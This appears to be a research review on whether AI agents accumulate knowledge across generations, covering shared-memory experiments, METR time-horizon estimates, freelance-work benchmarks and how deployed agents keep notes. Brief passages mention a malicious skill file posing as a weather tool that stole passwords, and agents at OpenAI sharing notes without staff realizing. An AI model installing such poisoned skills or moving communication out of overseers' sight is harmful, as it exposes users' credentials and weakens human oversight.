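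Two other experiments come closer to measuring what agents gain from their predecessors. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which they could donate to one another, and after each round the more successful half advised a new generation. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation and payoffs rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o, so inherited advice can make a population worse. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages, and other agents learned some that they could not construct alone. This is one ingredient of cumulative culture, but learning a finished language is only a single step.

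### Shared records of past attempts

Kim, He and colleagues (2026) measured task performance directly in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*. They archived successful attempts by more than 30 models, cut into segments of up to five steps. When an agent asks for help on a new task, a search finds a segment that began in a similar situation and shows what the earlier agent did next. The table gives average success rates for 34 models.

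| | Household tasks in a text game | Tasks on realistic websites |
|---|---|---|
| No archive | 47% | 18% |
| Archive with a simple search | 55% | 20% |
| Archive with the best trained ranking of results | 64% | 20% |

On the household tasks, agents also needed fewer steps, averaging 10.3 instead of 11.8. The website test had only 88 tasks, so the gain there is about two tasks. Agents benefited whether the earlier attempt came from a stronger or a weaker model. Even when they could retrieve only attempts at other types of household task, they succeeded 60% of the time.

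Kim and colleagues tested portions of the archive, from a tenth to the whole, to see whether a bigger one helps more. Success on household tasks rose with every increase in size. Success on websites dipped at the half-size archive and was highest with the full one. Neither pattern shows gains accelerating as the archive grows.

The size of the archive is also a poor proxy for the number of generations of agents. In the household archive, 78% of the segments came from one program that the game's developers had trained for it, and 99% came from three sources, so the agents were mostly reading material that others had supplied. A ready-made archive can produce a level jump, as it did here, but the experiment doesn't show whether each generation would improve on what the last one left.

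Other shared memories have had smaller or less regular effects. In *EpiCon* (2026), a memory shared by several agents raised average scores on eleven benchmarks by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with no memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that experience from other users helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, but a larger pool of experience did not necessarily help more.

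A group can also decide together what to record. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models worked on mathematics and science problems and checked one another's answers. A solution entered the shared memory only if every other model accepted it. The models also trained periodically on the accepted solutions, which changed their weights.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
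| The four models before the experiment | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8% |

Without the checks, the models ended up worse than they began, presumably because they were learning from one another's mistakes. With the checks and the shared memory but no change to their weights, they gained only four points, compared with 13 for the full system, so most of the improvement in these small models depended on training. Scores rose steadily over the rounds, and a group of different models levelled off at a higher score than groups of similar ones.

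### Could inherited knowledge speed up discovery?

None of these experiments found that knowledge grew faster as it accumulated, and most could not have found this because their measures had upper limits. Liu's worlds have at most eight facts to discover, and a benchmark score cannot go above 100%.

Hallgren (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cognitive Tools in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gives a theoretical reason to expect acceleration among agents that share tools. Some tools are useful only to agents that already have others. For example, a method for analysing a database is useless to an agent that can't query one. Advanced tools therefore can't spread until enough agents have the basic ones, but then they could spread quickly and make still more advanced tools possible. Hallgren predicts long quiet periods with abrupt changes between them, which would be a threshold effect followed by a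 rate change. No experiment supports this prediction yet.

Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, is better suited to testing it. Ten elements can form 55 pairs, counting each element paired with itself, and a hundred can form 5,050, so every discovery opens up more things to try. Most pairs produce nothing, however, so discoveries may not speed up. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the game to compare rules for sharing discoveries, and measures success by how many different elements the whole group has found. That number corresponds closely to the stock of knowledge in the equations of cultural evolution, but it can't exceed 720, the total number of elements in the game.

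Groups of agents may do better when they don't always share everything with everyone. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) found that groups whose connections changed over time did better at this game than groups in which all agents were always connected. Agents that see the same discoveries may all try the same next step, whereas partly separate groups can explore different paths and combine the results later.

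Research would be a harder and more relevant test because it has no fixed list of discoveries. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a server where separate teams of research agents upload their papers and can search other teams' papers as soon as they appear. If inherited knowledge speeds up discovery, teams with access to such a growing archive should pull further and further ahead of identical teams without it.

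## Capability trends and agents in everyday use

Tools that help agents keep notes have spread widely since early 2025. If they had caused a sudden jump in capability, it might appear in records of agent performance over time. The best-known record, METR's time horizon series, shows fast growth and some changes of pace, but none of these changes clearly coincides with a new scaffold. The series would also miss much of the effect of lasting memory, because METR's agents start each task with no prior information about the project.

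### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. One can write the curve as

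$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the agent's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the agent has a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.82. With that value, the agent has a 69% chance of success on a one-hour task and 29% on an eight-hour one.

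An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, they found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a jump equal to ten years of progress, the smallest that AI Impacts calls moderate, would multiply the horizon by about 145,000. Any jump in this series is likely to equal only months of progress.

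The table shows some of METR's estimates from before its tasks became too easy for the best models. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| When METR published it | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) |

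The latest increase surprised even people who follow the series closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks it had reached 12 hours. At the old pace, the increase from five hours to 12 would have taken almost nine months, but Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, about six months early.

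That calculation assumes the 12-hour estimate is accurate, which Cotra warns against. The test contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in the test, so its estimate depends on a few results. The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual estimates, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models alike.

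Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans can also distort METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

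Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Progress would seem to speed up as models passed through the lower range, even without any unusual improvement. All the estimates in the table are above that range, so this effect can't explain the rise from two hours to 12.

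METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

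### What coincided with the changes of pace

The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in time horizons since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. On that trend, Opus 4.6 was only about two months early. The faster pace began before Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025, so that harness can't have started it. The post points instead to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on tasks and reward it for good results. Developers were spending a growing share of their computing power on it, and the post predicts that progress will slow once that share is large.

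GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a more direct test of whether better memory handling produces a jump. OpenAI described it as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. If running out of context had been the main limit on agents, its time horizon should have jumped. METR found that the horizon was on trend, between the values expected from seven-month and four-month doubling times. It was only 18% longer than GPT-5's, a gain made over about three and a half months.

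METR's own scaffold may not have made full use of that training, so METR also tried the Codex scaffold and a simple one with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimate for Codex was under an hour. These runs were preliminary and used a somewhat different set of tasks, but neither they nor METR's later comparison of its scaffolds with commercial ones showed any sign of a jump that METR's scaffolds had missed.

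METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one for each model in its series, so a much better scaffold could raise the trend. Lasting memory is less likely to raise it, because the tasks are self-contained and METR compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An agent that had learned a company's code over six months would not score higher for it.

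The clearest change of slope in 2026 appears in a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the public part of the case relies heavily on this index. METR estimates that capabilities have recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

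Whether this is a jump or a change of rate depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, fits the data quite well by combining a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one afterward. With so few models, however, several different lines can fit.

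The possible jump coincides with a new and larger family of models, not with a new memory system. The faster slope is harder to explain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guesses perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing AI research. Research agents need scaffolds, so scaffolds may have contributed indirectly by making the models useful to researchers. Outsiders can't judge how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

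### From benchmark tasks to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

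| When | Agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first three figures appear in *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The last comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year, and almost quadrupled between the second row and the third.

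The scaffold changed along with the models. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would. It checks the files against the brief and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the budget runs out. The center thought the critic turned extra spending into better work. The budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models.

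All three new models in that round beat the old record, including GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Either better models or a better scaffold could explain that result, and separating the two would require running the older Opus 4.6 with the critic. Differences between the new models are somewhat more informative. Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which got 8.3% with the same kind of critic but a third of the budget. In November, Anthropic listed both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. If the three had similar scaffolds and budgets, much of the gain came from the model.

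The critic adds checking rather than memory. It probably misses some faults, since AI reviewers are poor judges of this work. When the center tried replacing its human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. Because each project in the index is a separate commission, agents have little chance to use what they learned on earlier jobs.

A client either accepts a project or doesn't, so the index can also rise quickly when many projects are just short of acceptable. Results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show how this can happen. The group tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and holds them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models met about two-thirds of the requirements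 on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task.

Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in the November test and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but both scored zero by the employee standard. A few more points in the right places could turn several of those zeros into passes within one release, producing a jump on a chart of completed tasks. Better notes might supply some of those points, for example by recording Epoch's preferred chart style. But it is less clear that notes would stop the models from relying on their first attempts or help them pick out the key findings, which they struggled to do.

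Data from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is harder for agents than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of agents. One extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal estimates of about 12 and nine minutes, for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

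The ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam's comparison converts benchmark scores into horizons that METR never measured, and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone to fulfill. But agents inside these companies can presumably use project files and internal documents, which METR's agents don't have. If lasting memory had already caused a large jump, one would expect to see it in real work.

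### How agents in use keep notes

Most working agents keep notes in ordinary text files. In Claude Code, a project can contain a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads when a session starts. It might contain the command that runs the tests, the team's conventions and an instruction not to change a certain folder. A person can open and correct this file or the progress notes that the agent writes for itself.

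Users build similar systems for themselves. Thompson of Stratechery lost track of his many software projects, so he set up an agent to record what he was working on, what was waiting for him and what he wanted to do next. He then made a version for his assistant, with a daily briefing and reminders, and calls the effect transformational. He later rebuilt the system, moving functions such as the reminders into fixed code. This is one user's impression, but it is a plausible case of a sudden local gain, in which an agent became much more useful to two people because it started keeping a list.

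Agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents, often use a more elaborate set of files. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, spent a month observing websites where such agents post messages to one another. Many agents described much the same arrangement:

- a long-term memory file with the main lessons
- a log for each day
- notes on how to use particular tools
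- skill files that other agents could install

Chen and colleagues say that shared default settings may explain part of the similarity between the agents' designs. The similarity therefore does not show that many agents independently found the best design. The agents did debate alternatives, however. One proposed three layers of memory, and another said it had cut its token use by 95% with a search system.

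The agents also passed on working methods. One published a way to turn emails into a podcast, and others suggested improvements. When a skill file that claimed to be a weather tool turned out to steal passwords, agents took less than 24 hours to build tools for checking skills. This sharing resembles cumulative culture more closely than most of the laboratory experiments do, because nobody assigned the tasks. However, one researcher categorized all the posts, people may have written some of them, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether agents became better at their jobs.

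Agents sometimes share notes where nobody planned for it, as those at OpenAI did for a time in 2026 without staff realizing it.

### When scaffold habits become model habits

The contributions of models and scaffolds are hard to separate because developers keep training models to do what scaffolds once made them do. Early language models often had to be told to write out their working before answering, and developers now train models to do so by default. Developers also used to teach tool use through instructions and examples in the prompt, and they now train models on large numbers of completed tasks. Compaction began as a function of the harness, and OpenAI later trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with it.

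In each case the scaffold shows that a behavior is useful and produces records of it, and the next model learns the behavior in training. The gain then appears on a progress chart under the new model's name, perhaps a few months late and mixed with the release's other improvements. This could smooth out a jump that a scaffold caused and make scaffolds look less important than they were.

Some made-up success rates show the difficulty. Suppose a developer releases a note-taking scaffold, then trains a new model to use it well.

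| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 50% |
| Newer model, trained to keep notes | 45% | 70% |

Success rises by 30 points in all. If one adds the notes first, they account for 10 points and the model change for 20. If one changes the model first, that change accounts for 5 points and the notes for 25. Both splits are valid because half of the gain comes from combining the two changes. Historical records usually contain only the success rates before either change and after both, so they can't show how much came from the combination.

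### More agents or more capable agents?

The use of agents can also jump while their ability improves gradually. Suppose a programmer hands over one-hour tasks only if the agent will succeed at least 80% of the time. If METR's curve has the same steepness for every model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed 69% of the time, Opus 4.5 79% and Opus 4.6 about 88%. The programmer would delegate these tasks only to Opus 4.6. If many programmers have similar standards, use could surge within weeks, although the success rate rose by only about ten points with each model.

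Something like this may explain the widespread impression that coding agents changed abruptly at the end of 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out around the same time as a major update to Claude Code. Users got a better model and a better scaffold together, and many tried handing over whole tasks for the first time. Their experience is good evidence that agents had become much more useful to them, but like Thompson's account of the period, it can't show how much of the change came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

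Moltbook, the largest of the websites that Chen and colleagues observed, grew even faster. It opened in late January 2026 and had 167,963 registered agents when they collected their data. The number later passed 2.8 million. But those first agents had written only 23,980 posts, so at least six in seven had never started a discussion. More than 130 such sites appeared within weeks, and at least 40% of them soon stopped working. Some of the sites were marketplaces where agents could hire one another or sell skills, but the total value of the trade was effectively zero.
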